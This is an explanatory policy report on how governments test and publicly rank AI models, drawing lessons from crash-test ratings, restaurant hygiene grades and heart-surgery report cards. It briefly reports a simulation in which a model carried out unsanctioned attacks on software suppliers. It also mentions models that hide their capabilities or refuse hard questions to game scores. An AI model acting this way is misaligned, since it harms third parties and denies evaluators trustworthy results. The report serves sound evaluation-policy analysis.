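# Independent Government Testing and Published Ranking of AI Systems

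## How governments test and rate products, and what they have done with AI

A comparative rating scheme tests competing products in the same way and publishes the results so that people can compare them. Crash-test stars for cars are a familiar example. A public body obtains ordinary production cars, crashes them under the same conditions and publishes a rating for each named model. The rating does not affect whether a car may be sold, so any pressure on the maker of a two-star car comes from buyers, insurers and journalists who have seen the rating.

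Since 2025, several government bodies have published side-by-side results for AI models, mainly the large language models that power chatbots. Most of these results appear in one-off reports, though a French public service also keeps a running ranking. How older product-rating schemes work and how AI products differ from cars both help determine whether governments could run something closer to crash-test star ratings for frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models available at a given time).

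### Ratings, approvals, certificates and private tests

It is easy to confuse a rating with approval before sale. In an approval system an official body decides whether a product may reach the market at all. A new medicine needs a licence, and in the European Union a new type of car needs approval from a national authority before its maker can sell it. The outcome is yes or no, so everything that passes looks the same to the buyer. A rating scheme picks up where approval leaves off, by showing the differences among products that are all legally on sale. (The United States has no such approval step for cars. Makers certify for themselves that their vehicles meet federal standards, and the agency that writes those standards also runs the ratings.)

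In certification paid for by the maker, a manufacturer pays a laboratory to test a product and, if it meets the relevant standard, may print the laboratory's mark on the box. The laboratory may do careful work, but the manufacturer chooses the laboratory, the timing and often the particular unit tested, and only the manufacturer and the laboratory normally learn of a failure. AI developers have similar relationships with independent evaluation firms. The Associated Press reported in *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting to the White House* (2026) that the large developers can limit these firms' access and do without their evaluations.

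Most government testing of frontier AI has been confidential, and often takes place before release. A developer gives a government team early access to a model, and the team looks for dangerous abilities and weak protections, then reports its findings to the developer and to officials. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested models since November 2023. In *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, AISI acknowledged that it had until then shared its results mainly inside government and with AI companies. Its American counterpart, a small centre in the Commerce Department, was called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) until the government renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) in autumn 2026. According to NIST's mission page for the centre, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards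 for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, it relies on voluntary agreements with developers.

Confidential testing can cover systems that ordinary customers cannot buy, such as an unreleased model or one with its filters switched off. But it depends on the developer's consent, and the public usually gets no comparison from it. In late 2024, AISI and the American centre did publish accounts of two joint pre-release tests, on Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. However, each test centred on one developer's new model, and neither was part of a programme to test everything on the market.

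### Three established schemes

The oldest of the three is the US government's New Car Assessment Program (NCAP), which dates from the late 1970s. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) buys new cars, crashes them and awards one to five stars. In the frontal test, a car hits a fixed barrier at 35 miles per hour with dummies the size of an average man and a small woman strapped into the front seats. NHTSA converts the forces recorded on each dummy's head, neck, chest and legs into a chance of an injury serious enough to put a person in hospital. For each dummy, a chance below 10% earns five stars, 10% to 15% earns four, 15% to 20% earns three, 20% to 40% earns two, and anything higher earns one. In other tests, NHTSA drives a 3,000-pound barrier into the car's side, slides the car sideways into a pole and measures its resistance to rolling over. NHTSA publishes the test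 procedures and test reports as well as the stars, and it invites public comment on proposed changes to the tests.

NHTSA's frontal and side crash ratings use the same stars but support different comparisons. NHTSA warns that frontal ratings can be compared only between vehicles within about 250 pounds of each other, because hitting a fixed barrier is equivalent to a head-on collision with a similar car. In a crash between a small car with five stars and a heavy pickup with four, the car may well protect its occupants less. Side ratings can be compared across all vehicles because the same barrier strikes each one.

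Euro NCAP does similar work in Europe and also awards stars, but it is an association, not a government body. Its members include national governments, motoring clubs and consumer groups, and it has no legal power over carmakers. European authorities have already approved every car it rates, so its stars, too, only compare legal products. Its main relevance to AI is that it shows governments can back such a scheme without any one of them owning it.

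The third scheme, a long-standing evaluation of face recognition software, is run by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's measurement laboratory. Developers submit their programs, and NIST runs them on its own computers against a large collection of face images, which it keeps secret so that developers can't fit their software to the test. It then publishes, under each developer's name, how often a program treats two different people as the same person and how often it fails to match two pictures of one person. Participation is voluntary, however, and developers decide what to hand over, which is a weaker guarantee than testers get by buying a car from a dealer.

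### The parts of a chatbot

A tester who rates a chatbot in any of these ways has to say which part of it the rating describes. OpenAI's chatbot, ChatGPT, for example, is built around a model, a trained network that takes in text and produces text in reply. A model is a very large file of numbers, called weights or parameters, that are set during training. OpenAI has used a succession of models in ChatGPT, including GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

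A person uses the whole system, which includes the model, the instructions that OpenAI places before every conversation, the filters that screen questions and answers, tools such as web search, and settings such as how long the model may reason before it replies. Two systems with the same model can behave quite differently.

A snapshot is one fixed, dated version of a model. An endpoint is the online access point through which a hosted model receives queries. When another company builds a customer-service assistant on an OpenAI model, its software sends each customer's question to an endpoint and gets the answer back, while the model stays on servers that OpenAI or a cloud provider controls. An open-weight model is one whose developer has published its weights, so anyone can download it and run it on their own machines. OpenAI has released one, gpt-oss, but most of its models are closed,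 as are Anthropic's. Several leading Chinese developers, including DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, have released their models with open weights.

Safeguards are the measures that make a system refuse or block harmful requests. If someone asks ChatGPT for help breaking into a bank's network, the model may refuse because it was trained to, or a separate filter may block the request or the answer. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), a report on a Chinese open-weight model, calls the first a model-level safeguard and the second a system-level safeguard. A developer can quickly switch off a system-level filter for a trusted tester. Someone who downloads an open-weight model gets none of the filters on the developer's own service and can also remove much of the refusal training.

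A scaffold is software that lets a model use tools and act over many steps. With one, a chatbot can try to fix a bug by opening the files, changing the code, running it and trying again, rather than only explaining the fix. Scaffolds can change results considerably. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, AISI compared agents on a public set of software-engineering problems and found that in late 2024, when the gap was widest, the best scaffolds raised the average success rate by almost 40% over a minimal one. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, like that set of software problems. In a held-out benchmark, the tester keeps the tasks secret so that nobody can train a model on them, as NIST does with its face images.

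### Comparisons that governments have published

The US reports look most like product tests. On 30 September 2025 CAISI published a comparison of three models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek with four American ones on performance, cost, security and censorship. It later published reports on Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking, DeepSeek's V4 Pro, and GLM-5.2 from the Beijing company Z.ai. All four reports name the models and give their scores side by side.

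| Published | Chinese model under study | Models alongside it in the main comparison | Tests |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| September 2025 | DeepSeek R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 | GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, gpt-oss, Opus 4 | 19 benchmarks |
| December 2025 | Kimi K2 Thinking | GPT-5, Opus 4, gpt-oss and the three earlier DeepSeek models | 8 capability benchmarks; censorship in four languages |
| May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4 mini, Opus 4.6 | 9 capability benchmarks; cost |
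| July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Mythos Preview, Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5, DeepSeek V4 Pro | 9 capability benchmarks; resistance to hijacking; safeguards |

The third report shows that an independent tester's results can differ from a developer's. By DeepSeek's own figures, V4 Pro was about level with American models released two months earlier. CAISI tested it on a set of benchmarks it had committed to in advance, some of them held-out, and found that it performed more like a model from eight months earlier.

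Even so, a buyer could not use these reports as a guide to the market. Each evaluates a Chinese release and includes American models only for comparison, because the White House's AI Action Plan directed the centre to evaluate frontier models from China. The models compared and the benchmarks also change between reports, so scores are not always comparable. CAISI warned, for example, that its censorship scores for Kimi K2 Thinking were not directly comparable with those in its first report because it had since expanded the question set. By November 2026 the centre had stopped publishing such reports.

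The British institute was slower to publish comparisons of named models. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 drew on two years of tests of more than 30 systems, but AISI pooled the results into trends and stated that it did not intend to "benchmark or compare specific models or developers". In 2026 it changed course, at least for hacking skills, and published evaluations of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in April and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 soon afterwards. The Decoder reported that the second evaluation charted ten models on the same set of security exercises, in which a model must break into a program to find a hidden string.

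In July 2026 AISI found that the open-weight models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed frontier models released four to seven months before them. That month AISI and CAISI also jointly published a preliminary assessment of Moonshot's Kimi K3, which found that its cyber abilities trailed those of the leading American closed models. A September report found that, in simulations, GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks on software suppliers more often than earlier OpenAI models had. These reports compare named products, but on such narrow questions that they are very useful to a security official and of little use to a school choosing a chatbot.

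France's is the only one of these efforts that looks like a league table. The Ministry of Culture and the state's digital directorate opened a public website called compar:IA in October 2024. A visitor types any question, sees answers from two unnamed models, picks the better one and then learns which models they were. The paper *compar:IA* (Termignon, Zilinskas and colleagues, 2026) reports that the site offered 104 models by February 2026 and had gathered more than 250,000 votes. Since November 2025 the team has published a ranking, updated weekly and built with PEReN, a government unit of digital-regulation specialists. It gives each model a strength score, fitted so that the gap between two scores predicts how often users will prefer one model to the other.

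The first edition of the compar:IA ranking put Mistral Medium 3.1, from the French company Mistral, ahead of models from Google and Alibaba. The French business school aivancity then objected, in *Popularity, Bias, and Sovereignty*, that the ranking records preferences, not performance. The objection is fair, and the site's team largely concedes it. Termignon and colleagues describe the ranking as exploratory and educational, and warn that it depends on who visits the site and what they ask. Both models in a pairing answer the same question, but the questions differ between pairings, and nobody checks whether the winning answer was true. compar:IA therefore does the publishing part of a comparative rating scheme well but lacks the fixed test.

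The Dutch data protection authority, which also coordinates the country's supervision of AI, ran the test closest to ordinary consumers' concerns. A week before the October 2025 parliamentary election, it published a comparison of four chatbots with two established online voting aids, Kieskompas and StemWijzer. Firstpost named the four as ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and Le Chat. According to Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *AP warns* (2025), the chatbots put one of the same two parties first in more than 56% of cases, and one chatbot did so in more than 80%. Some other parties almost never came first, even when the test input matched their positions exactly. The authority used these results to warn voters against chatbots in general rather than to recommend the best of the four.

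It has since repeated the test. *Beantwoording Kamervragen Bikker (ChristenUnie) over het bericht dat AI-gegenereerde stemhulpen kiezers misleiden* (2026), a February briefing note from the Dutch interior ministry, gives 12 March 2026, shortly before municipal elections, as the expected date of the new report. It also says that the first test had led the ministry to open talks with the large chatbot providers, so publication had at least some effect beyond press coverage.

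Other governments have so far worked together more on testing methods than on rankings. In February 2026, an international network of government evaluators, with members from nine countries and the European Union, published a list of agreed practices for automated AI testing, according to NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026). The compar:IA team has adapted its site to other languages and plans to publish Danish data next.

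### Where the comparison with cars breaks down

Carmakers can now update a car's software after it leaves the factory, but its body and airbags stay the same. The developer of a hosted chatbot, however, can replace the model, rewrite its instructions or tighten a filter overnight, for everyone at once, without changing the product's name. Versions with similar names can also perform very differently. The names DeepSeek R1 and R1-0528 differ only by a date, yet CAISI measured the later version solving about twice as many tasks on one of its hacking benchmarks. A rating labelled only "DeepSeek R1" would have misdescribed one of them.

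AI products also behave inconsistently. A language model usually picks each next word at random from a set of likely ones, so it can answer the same question correctly one day and wrongly the next without having changed. Testers therefore learn much less about a model from one attempt at a task than NHTSA learns about a car from one crash, which is why AISI normally had each model attempt each task ten times. Results also depend on a question's wording and language. Kimi K2 Thinking's answers to politically sensitive questions from CAISI matched about 26% of the Chinese Communist Party's talking points in Chinese and about 7% in English.

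Cars of the same model and trim are nearly identical, but two people who use the same chatbot may get different systems, because providers can vary the model, settings and filters by subscription, country or type of customer. A government tester may therefore get a different system from the one the public uses. For the capability scores in its GLM-5.2 report, CAISI used versions of the American models with their system-level safeguards switched off, which the public could not get. It used versions with safeguards on for the safeguard tests. CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2 and ran it on its own cloud servers, in a compressed form that seemed to match the one Z.ai serves to users. It cautioned that tests through Z.ai's own endpoint might produce different results, especially on security and safeguards.

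## Deciding what the rating is for and whether publishing it will help

Before a government picks any test for AI products, it has to decide what it hopes the rating will change. Published ratings may lead buyers to switch to better products, or lead makers to improve their products because they expect someone to compare them. The US crash-test programme aims at both. According to GAO's *Vehicle Safety* (2005), a review by the audit office of the US Congress, the programme's goals are to encourage market forces that prompt manufacturers to build safer vehicles, and to give the public objective information.

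A rating meant to work through buyers' choices has to reach buyers when they are choosing. If it is meant to work by putting pressure on makers, it may need only a few attentive readers, such as journalists and rival firms. In their study of hospital ratings, Hibbard, Stockard and Tusler (2005) distinguished three reasons a hospital might improve: fear of losing patients, concern for its reputation, and its staff's own wish to do better after seeing their results. A private report can prompt the third just as well as a public one.

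### Crash tests and deaths on the road

Following a rating does little good for buyers or makers unless the products that score well are also better in use. Highly rated cars mostly are, although this is hard to establish because careful drivers may choose them. To address this, Harless and Hoffer (2007), in *Do laboratory frontal crash test programs predict driver fatality risk?*, compared versions of the same vehicle line, such as a three-star saloon and its five-star successor, which probably attract similar drivers. Among passenger cars, they found large differences in the risk of death between vehicles with five stars from the US government and those with fewer. The pattern did not hold for trucks. According to VCU (2007), the Virginia university where both economists worked, trucks with the worst rating had lower driver death rates on average than trucks with the best.

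Swedish records support the European star ratings for car safety. Kullgren, Axelsson and colleagues, in *Developments in car crash safety* (2019), used police reports of 202,360 two-car crashes and emergency-care reports of 57,863 injuries. The risk of a fatal injury was 40% lower (±16 percentage points) in five-star cars than in two-star cars, and the risk of permanent medical impairment was 42% lower.

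The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American car insurers, runs its own crash tests and has compared the ratings with driver deaths on the road. In its small overlap test, introduced in 2012, only the front corner of the car hits a barrier. IIHS's *Small overlap front crash rating program delivers real-world benefits* (2023) reports that drivers of cars rated "good" were 12% less likely to die in a frontal crash than drivers of cars rated "poor". For cars one step below "good" the figure was 11%, so nearly all the measured benefit came from moving out of the bottom ratings. The benefit in small overlap crashes is probably larger, but the crash records did not identify them, so the researchers counted every frontal crash. IIHS found a bigger difference for its side-impact test, with drivers of "good" vehicles 70% less likely to die in a left-side crash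 than drivers of "poor" ones, according to Work Truck's *Vehicles With Good Side-Impact Safety Ratings Reduce Driver Risk* (2011).

Evidence that car buyers switch is thinner. In IIHS's *Subaru, Volvo dealers report sales boost from good crash test ratings*, dealers reported that sales of the Volvo S60 rose 41% in the week after a good result and sales of the Subaru Forester rose 14%, while sales of the Jeep Patriot fell 2%. Cicchino's *Consumer Response to Vehicle Safety Ratings* (2015) examined ratings of systems that help prevent frontal crashes. Sales at every surveyed carmaker fell in the week after the announcement, but sales of models with rated systems from four makers fell 41% less than sales of Hyundai models. Both findings cover about a week of sales, so neither shows whether the effect lasted.

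Carmakers' response is much easier to see. When IIHS introduced the driver-side small overlap test, about 10% of the vehicles it tested earned a good rating and 40% a poor one. By 2023 virtually every vehicle was rated good. IIHS (2026) estimates that improvements of this kind, across five of its tests, saved 48,352 lives between 1999 and 2024. Its researchers compared death rates for good and lower-rated vehicles and calculated how many more people would have died if the share of good ratings had never risen. This method credits the tests with the entire rise, but some of it would surely have come anyway from new technology and regulation. The US government, for example, adopted a roof-strength standard similar to IIHS's own. The total is also the tester's own estimate, and is probably closer to an upper limit than a best guess. Still, carmakers redesigned their cars to pass a test that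 no law required, and drivers were less likely to die in the redesigned cars.

### Restaurant grades in Los Angeles

The most quoted case for simple public grades comes from Los Angeles County. In January 1998, two months after a television station broadcast hidden-camera footage of dirty kitchens, the county began giving restaurants a grade card after each hygiene inspection. Within a year, most of its cities required owners to display the card in the window. In *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (2003), Jin and Leslie matched inspection records with confidential sales-tax data and added hospital admissions from across California. They found that the cards raised inspection scores by about 5% and cut hospital admissions for food-borne illness by 20%. They also found that a restaurant's revenue had not varied with its hygiene score before the cards, but afterwards an A grade brought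 in about 5% more revenue than a B.

Inspectors may mark more generously once they know that a B costs the owner money, so better grades alone don't show that kitchens are cleaner. Jin and Leslie's most important evidence was the fall in hospital admissions for illness.

Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019), in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, began to doubt that figure while designing a trial of restaurant grades around Seattle. Hospital admissions for food poisoning varied so much by chance that the trial would have been unlikely to detect even a 20% effect. They returned to the California data, extended the admissions records from five years to 26 and added reports of laboratory-confirmed illnesses. In the longer record, they found a large salmonella outbreak, linked to eggs, that had hit Southern California before grading began and was subsiding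 as it was introduced. Reported salmonella rates fell by 41% in 1998 in adjacent Orange County, which had no restaurant grades, and by about 20% in Los Angeles. When Ho and colleagues ran the original analysis as if the rest of Southern California had adopted grades, they found an effect about as large as the one in Los Angeles.

They also found a fault in the statistics. The original study used other digestive illnesses as a check, since cleaner kitchens should not affect them. The effect of grading should then be

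(change in food-borne admissions in Los Angeles − change elsewhere) − (change in other digestive admissions in Los Angeles − change elsewhere).

But the original model fitted a single trend to both kinds of illness outside Los Angeles, although one was falling and the other rising. When the comparison is the rest of Southern California, food-borne admissions fell by 0.19 on a logarithmic scale in both places, while other digestive admissions rose by 0.08 in Los Angeles and 0.09 outside it. The formula therefore gives an effect of about zero, whereas the original model gives −0.28, which would mean a fall of roughly a quarter. When the comparison is all the rest of California, correcting the model shrinks the effect but does not remove it. The remaining effect is no longer statistically significant once the analysis also counts campylobacter, another common food-borne infection.

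In a reply under the same title, Jin and Leslie (2019) stood by their conclusion for California as a whole. They agreed that the fall in Los Angeles was not significant compared with the rest of the south, but suggested that the county's rule might also have improved restaurants in neighbouring counties. Ho and colleagues had tested for this spillover and found no significant sign of it. Salmonella was also already falling across the region before the rule was introduced in 1998. The health benefit is therefore unproven. Nobody in this exchange disputed the findings on scores and revenue, so those still stand, but without the hospital result it is hard to know how much of the rise in scores came from cleaner kitchens rather than more lenient marking.

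Grading can also use up inspectors' time. Ho's earlier article, *Fudging the Nudge* (2012), drew on more than 700,000 inspections in ten jurisdictions. It concluded that New York's inspectors differed too much for the city's grades to be reliable, and that grading had distorted how the city used its enforcement staff.

Diners do seem to respond when they see a bad score. *Digitizing Disclosure* describes a collaboration with the city of San Francisco and the review site Yelp to show hygiene scores on restaurants' pages. Purchase intentions for low-scoring restaurants fell by 12% relative to the others, and by a further 9% when the page carried an explicit warning. Restaurants that had received a warning were also less likely to receive a second.

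### Surgeons who avoided the sickest patients

Publishing death rates did harm in heart surgery. In December 1990, New York began publishing each hospital's death rate after coronary bypass surgery, and it later added rates for each surgeon. Pennsylvania followed in November 1992. Both states adjusted the rates for how ill the patients had been, but surgeons know things about their patients that databases don't record. Bypass surgery is also usually planned, so surgeons can decline to operate.

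Dranove, Kessler and colleagues (2003), in *Is More Information Better?*, compared trends in the two states with trends in the rest of the country from 1987 to 1994. They followed about 1.77 million elderly people admitted with a heart attack, whether or not they later had a bypass. Because a heart attack is an emergency, hospitals have little control over who arrives. After publication began, heart-attack patients in the two states became more likely to have a bypass, but the whole increase was among healthier patients. Sicker patients, meaning those who had been in hospital during the previous year, became less likely to get angioplasty, the main alternative for opening a blocked artery. Their rate of readmission with heart failure rose by about 2.3 percentage points, on a base of 9.4%, and their rate of repeat heart attacks rose by about half a percentage point, on a base of 5.5%. Hospital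 spending also rose.

Dranove and colleagues would have reported a success if they had looked only at people who had a bypass. Deaths within a year in that group fell by about one percentage point, much as earlier and more favourable studies had found, because surgeons were operating on healthier people. In a survey they cite, 63% of cardiac surgeons said they accepted only healthier candidates because of the report cards.

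They did not conclude that report cards are always harmful. The sickest heart-attack patients increasingly went to teaching hospitals, which may have suited them better, and the data covered at most the first four years of each programme. Their main suggestion was to publish results for everyone with a given illness rather than only for those who have a given operation, so that turning a patient away would no longer improve the score.

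That advice applies quite directly to AI. Unlike a carmaker, which cannot choose the crashes its car will face, a developer can change which questions its chatbot will answer. If a scheme counted only wrong answers, a developer could raise its score by having the chatbot decline hard questions about drug interactions or tenancy law, and the people who most needed help would get less of it. The tester can guard against this by scoring every question in the set and reporting refusals separately. Publishing scores helped with cars because it was hard to get a good score without building a safer car. An AI developer may have easier ways to get one, including tuning its model to the test.

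### Three things a scheme could rate

A rating could measure how useful a system is for the work people want from it, such as summarising a lease or fixing a software bug. It could also measure resistance to misuse and error, which covers how well the system resists attempts to get help with crimes, how often it invents facts and whether a hidden instruction on a web page can hijack it. A third option is to measure dangerous capability, meaning what a model could do for an attacker if it had no safeguards.

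For usefulness and resistance, a higher score is generally better, provided readers see the two together, because a chatbot can resist all misuse by refusing every request. For dangerous capability, neither a high score nor a low one is better. A model that can find a flaw in a bank's software can help a thief break in or help the bank's staff fix the flaw. A government that ranked the strongest attackers first would give developers a reason to build stronger ones, and carmakers' response to the small overlap test shows how well such pressure can work. Ranking the weakest first would reward models that are bad at security work or that hide what they can do.

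A public list headed "most capable at attack" could also help attackers. Someone planning to extort hospitals could use it to choose a model without weeks of trial and error. The risk is greatest with open-weight models, which a developer cannot recall once people have downloaded them. AISI's finding that two Chinese open-weight models were only months behind closed ones on cyber tasks helps defenders decide how quickly to patch, but it may also help attackers decide which model to download.

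One reasonable objection is that skilled attackers can run their own comparisons, so a government list would mainly help less skilled ones. How much it would help them is guesswork for now.

Such a list could also serve as advertising. First place in an official ranking of hacking ability looks like evidence of general intelligence, and a developer could show it to investors and corporate customers. More careful testing would make the ranking more persuasive to them.

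A government can still inform the public about dangerous capabilities. It can announce that models on the market have passed a given level, or pool its results into trends without naming products, as AISI did in 2025. It can also publish how well each product's safeguards hold while withholding the test tasks and the methods that got past the safeguards. A table of safeguards does show which product is easiest to misuse, but the developer can improve its position by strengthening its safeguards, which is the aim of the scheme, and the tester can warn it some weeks before publishing. Warning does less good for an open-weight model, because the developer can't change copies that people have already downloaded.

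### Who will read it

What a tester must measure also depends on who will use the results.

| Reader | Decision to make | What to measure | What to test |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Consumers | Which chatbot to use or pay for | Accuracy on everyday questions, invented facts, privacy, suitability for children | The free and standard paid versions, on default settings |
| Public purchasers | Which product to buy and on what terms | Performance on the office's own tasks, data security, cost | The exact configuration in the contract |
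| Legislators | Whether the law needs to change | How common failures are across the market, and whether they are becoming rarer | A wide range of products, with tests that stay comparable over time |
| Security agencies | What attackers may soon be able to do | The most a model can do with safeguards off | Unrestricted versions, including unreleased ones |

A test that suits one audience can mislead another. CAISI measured the capabilities of American models with their filters off. Those scores are useful to a security agency, which wants to know the worst case, but they describe a version of the product that consumers can't buy.

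The purchaser's row has a real example in the March 2026 agreement between CAISI and the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for US federal agencies, to evaluate AI tools before agencies use them. FedScoop's *GSA, NIST team up to evaluate AI before agency deployments* reports that CAISI will support USAi, a GSA platform where agencies can experiment with various models. CAISI will also help GSA evaluate advanced models, choose and interpret benchmarks, and run hands-on tests in real federal work. The two bodies also plan to produce guidelines and checklists for other agencies. *Creating an AI Testbed for Government* (Huang, 2022) had earlier proposed a federal testbed for AI that the government buys.

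A purchaser is well placed to run this kind of test because it knows which tasks matter and can reserve the right to test in the contract. At the time, GSA was circulating a draft clause that would let the government assess systems for bias, truthfulness, safety and "unsolicited ideological content", among other things. A developer that wants federal business then has a good reason to fix any problems the tests find, even if the public never sees the results. Car buyers apply such pressure only in aggregate and, judging by sales figures, unevenly.

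GSA's assessments would be less useful to other readers. How well a model handles federal paperwork is a poor guide for a parent, and a purchaser's criteria may include political ones that other buyers do not share. GSA's spokesman did not respond when FedScoop asked how the agency would score models and whether it would publish the assessments. If they stay internal, a school district considering the same product will have to repeat the work or rely on the seller's claims.

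### Public ratings or confidential tests

The most direct evidence for publishing comes from hospitals in Wisconsin. *Does Publicizing Hospital Performance Stimulate Quality Improvement Efforts?* (Hibbard, Stockard and Tusler, 2003) compared public reporting with private reports sent only to the hospital. According to The Hospitalist, the study counted improvement projects in heart and maternity care at 24 hospitals in an existing public scheme and at 98 others, some of which had only a private report. Hospitals in the public scheme ran more of these projects. A follow-up, *Hospital Performance Reports* (Hibbard, Stockard and Tusler, 2005), found improvement in the clinical area that the public report covered, and consumer surveys suggested that the report had affected hospitals' reputations. Low-scoring hospitals did not lose a significant share of their patients, so concern for reputation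 is a more likely explanation than lost business. But the 24 hospitals were already in the public scheme and may have differed from the rest in other ways.

A defender of confidential testing can accept all this and reply that AI developers can stop cooperating more easily than hospitals can. A government team that relies on voluntary access may struggle to get a developer's unreleased model soon after publicly ranking that developer last. Public comparison also gives developers a motive to game their scores, as the surgeons did.

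A good argument for confidential testing is that some flaws are dangerous to publish before they are fixed. If a tester finds a way round a popular chatbot's filters, publishing it at once would give everyone the method, whereas a private report lets the developer fix the flaw first. Confidential testers can also examine a model before release, when a serious problem is easiest to fix. The argument against secrecy is that it protects the public only until the flaw is fixed. After that it mainly protects the developer, and a developer that ignores a private finding faces no consequences. Publication can bring results that a private letter might not, such as the Dutch interior ministry's talks with chatbot providers.

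A government can publish different kinds of results in different ways. It can publish usefulness scores under each product's name immediately, because they carry little security risk. Results on resistance to attack can follow after the developer has had a fixed time to make repairs, with the attack method left out. Detailed findings on dangerous capabilities can go to the agencies and companies that have to defend against them, while the public gets a short statement of the overall level.

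An official who decides which results are too dangerous to publish could use the same power to withhold results that are merely embarrassing. This is a practical concern in the United States, where the Associated Press reported in 2026 that staff at the Commerce Department's AI testing centre were reporting to the White House. A scheme can make abuse harder by listing in advance the kinds of result it will withhold and announcing each time it withholds one.

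## Choosing which products and versions to test

A government cannot test every AI product on sale. NHTSA crash-tests roughly 40 vehicles a year, and AI products come in more versions than one team could test. The choice of what to test affects the ranking, because products the tester leaves out go unranked and one unusually good or bad version can end up representing a whole product. Written rules help, as does working in a fixed order: listing the products on the market, deciding what counts as one product, choosing among the products, and then choosing which version of each to test.

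### Listing the market

NHTSA builds its list from information it collects from carmakers. According to a 2025 filing, this includes each vehicle's make, model, body style, projected sales and the date it becomes available. NHTSA sent its *Request Letter* for the 2021 model year to the carmakers' trade association while choosing among 2021 cars and any 2022 cars launching early. Euro NCAP asks for more detail. Its *Vehicle Selection, Specification, Testing and Retesting Protocol* (2025), which took effect in January 2026, requires the maker to identify every variant (each combination of body, engine and drive train) in a model range, including variants not yet on sale.

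Nobody keeps a comparable register of AI products. The research organisation Epoch AI comes closest for models. Epoch AI's *DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp* ranks that model among 242 models, up from 142 at its release in September 2025. But a single model can power a free app, a paid app, a developer endpoint and many other companies' products, so a list of the products people use would be much longer.

A tester could first look for products on developers' websites, app stores, cloud catalogues and model-sharing sites, then send every developer a form like NHTSA's. The form would ask for each product's name, the model snapshot it uses, the countries and subscription tiers that get it, and the number of users. Some developers will treat user numbers as a trade secret. For their products, the tester can publish its own estimates based on surveys and web traffic, and invite corrections. Download counts are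 a weaker guide to the number of people using an open-weight model, because one download may serve a single hobbyist or a company with a million customers.

### What counts as one product

NHTSA sometimes splits one model name into several entries. Its 2021 list has six entries for the Ford Transit Wagon, one for each combination of three roof heights and two seating layouts. Roof height and passenger load could plausibly affect how easily a van tips over, so one result might not have held for all six. The 2026 list separates the Toyota RAV4 Hybrid from the RAV4 Plug-in Hybrid, and the Subaru Outback from the Outback Wilderness.

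By the same reasoning, two versions of an AI system are separate products if the difference between them could change the score, which a new colour scheme for the app would not. DeepSeek R1 and R1-0528 would need separate entries because CAISI measured a large gap between them on hacking tasks.

Products from different companies can also be nearly identical. Euro NCAP uses two terms for such cars. A "corporate twin" carries another brand and has minor styling differences, such as a different grille, but is otherwise identical, including its safety equipment. A "partner" is similar enough in structure to another model that Euro NCAP reuses most of that model's crash results, but it still runs some tests on the partner and assesses it separately.

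Most third-party AI products are only partly equivalent to other products built on the same model. Suppose a company sells a homework helper built on an OpenAI model. Its skill at algebra probably comes mostly from the model, so a tester could reuse the model's maths results after checking that the snapshot and settings match. How it responds to a child who mentions self-harm depends heavily on instructions and filters that the company added, so the tester would have to test that separately. Two products are fully equivalent only if they have the same model, instructions, filters and settings, which only the companies involved can confirm.

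### Choosing by use or by risk

NHTSA chooses which vehicles to test mainly by sales. The 2004 version of its *Frequently Asked Questions* lists three grounds for picking a new vehicle: high predicted sales, a structural redesign, or improved safety equipment. The last two save money by directing tests to cars whose old results may no longer hold. An unchanged car keeps its earlier result, called a carried-over rating here.

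This lets a few dozen tests cover most of the market. For 2025, NHTSA chose 37 vehicles and calculated that, together with carried-over ratings, they would cover about 87% of the new fleet. The 2023 figure was 86%. For 2021, the agency listed 45 vehicles plus the 2020 Tesla Model Y and put their coverage at about 89%. NHTSA didn't mention carried-over ratings in that announcement, but the 2021 crash-test list contains no Honda-branded cars, so the 89% almost certainly includes carried-over ratings.

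Cars outside the list must still meet federal standards. The ratings label shows "Not Rated" for any crash condition NHTSA hasn't tested the car in, so the ratings don't help someone shopping for an untested rare model.

Under Euro NCAP's rules, a member of the association, a carmaker or an outside organisation can nominate any model on sale or about to launch, regardless of sales volume, provided the nominator pays for the tests. This allows models that sell in small numbers to be rated, but it also lets carmakers put forward the cars they expect to do well. Nominations by members limit this problem. If a model is still unrated six months after the first registrations, a member may sponsor the tests.

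Carmakers have some influence over coverage in the United States as well. *You've got a 4-star safety rating, now what?*, by the test laboratory Calspan, describes an optional programme in which a maker can request a test of a car that NHTSA did not select. For some driver-assistance features on 2026 models, NHTSA (2025) gives credit when the maker attests that the car would pass. A maker that expects a poor result can choose not to apply. NHTSA's *Trump's Transportation Department Releases First-Ever Pedestrian Safety Test Results* reports that 102 models from ten makers met the criteria in the first pedestrian-protection results, in September 2026. A car's page can also show that it failed, that its rating is pending or that nobody submitted it. "Not submitted" is more informative than a blank, though a reader still cannot tell whether the car would have failed.

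CAISI has chosen models for their capability and country of origin. A month after release, Kimi K2 Thinking had only a tenth as many downloads on the model-sharing site Hugging Face as DeepSeek R1 had at the same age, and less than a twentieth as many as OpenAI's gpt-oss. An agency that chose models by sales would probably have skipped it. CAISI tested it and found it was the most capable Chinese model at the time of its release, which a security agency wants to know even if few people use the model.

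A scheme for the public could choose most products by use and reserve a few places for risk. A product could qualify for a reserved place if it is aimed at children, can act on a user's files or accounts, has weights that anyone can download, or shows a sharp jump in capability. The tester should publish these criteria before choosing products. Otherwise an official could use "risk" as an excuse to single out a developer the government dislikes.

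### Choosing the version

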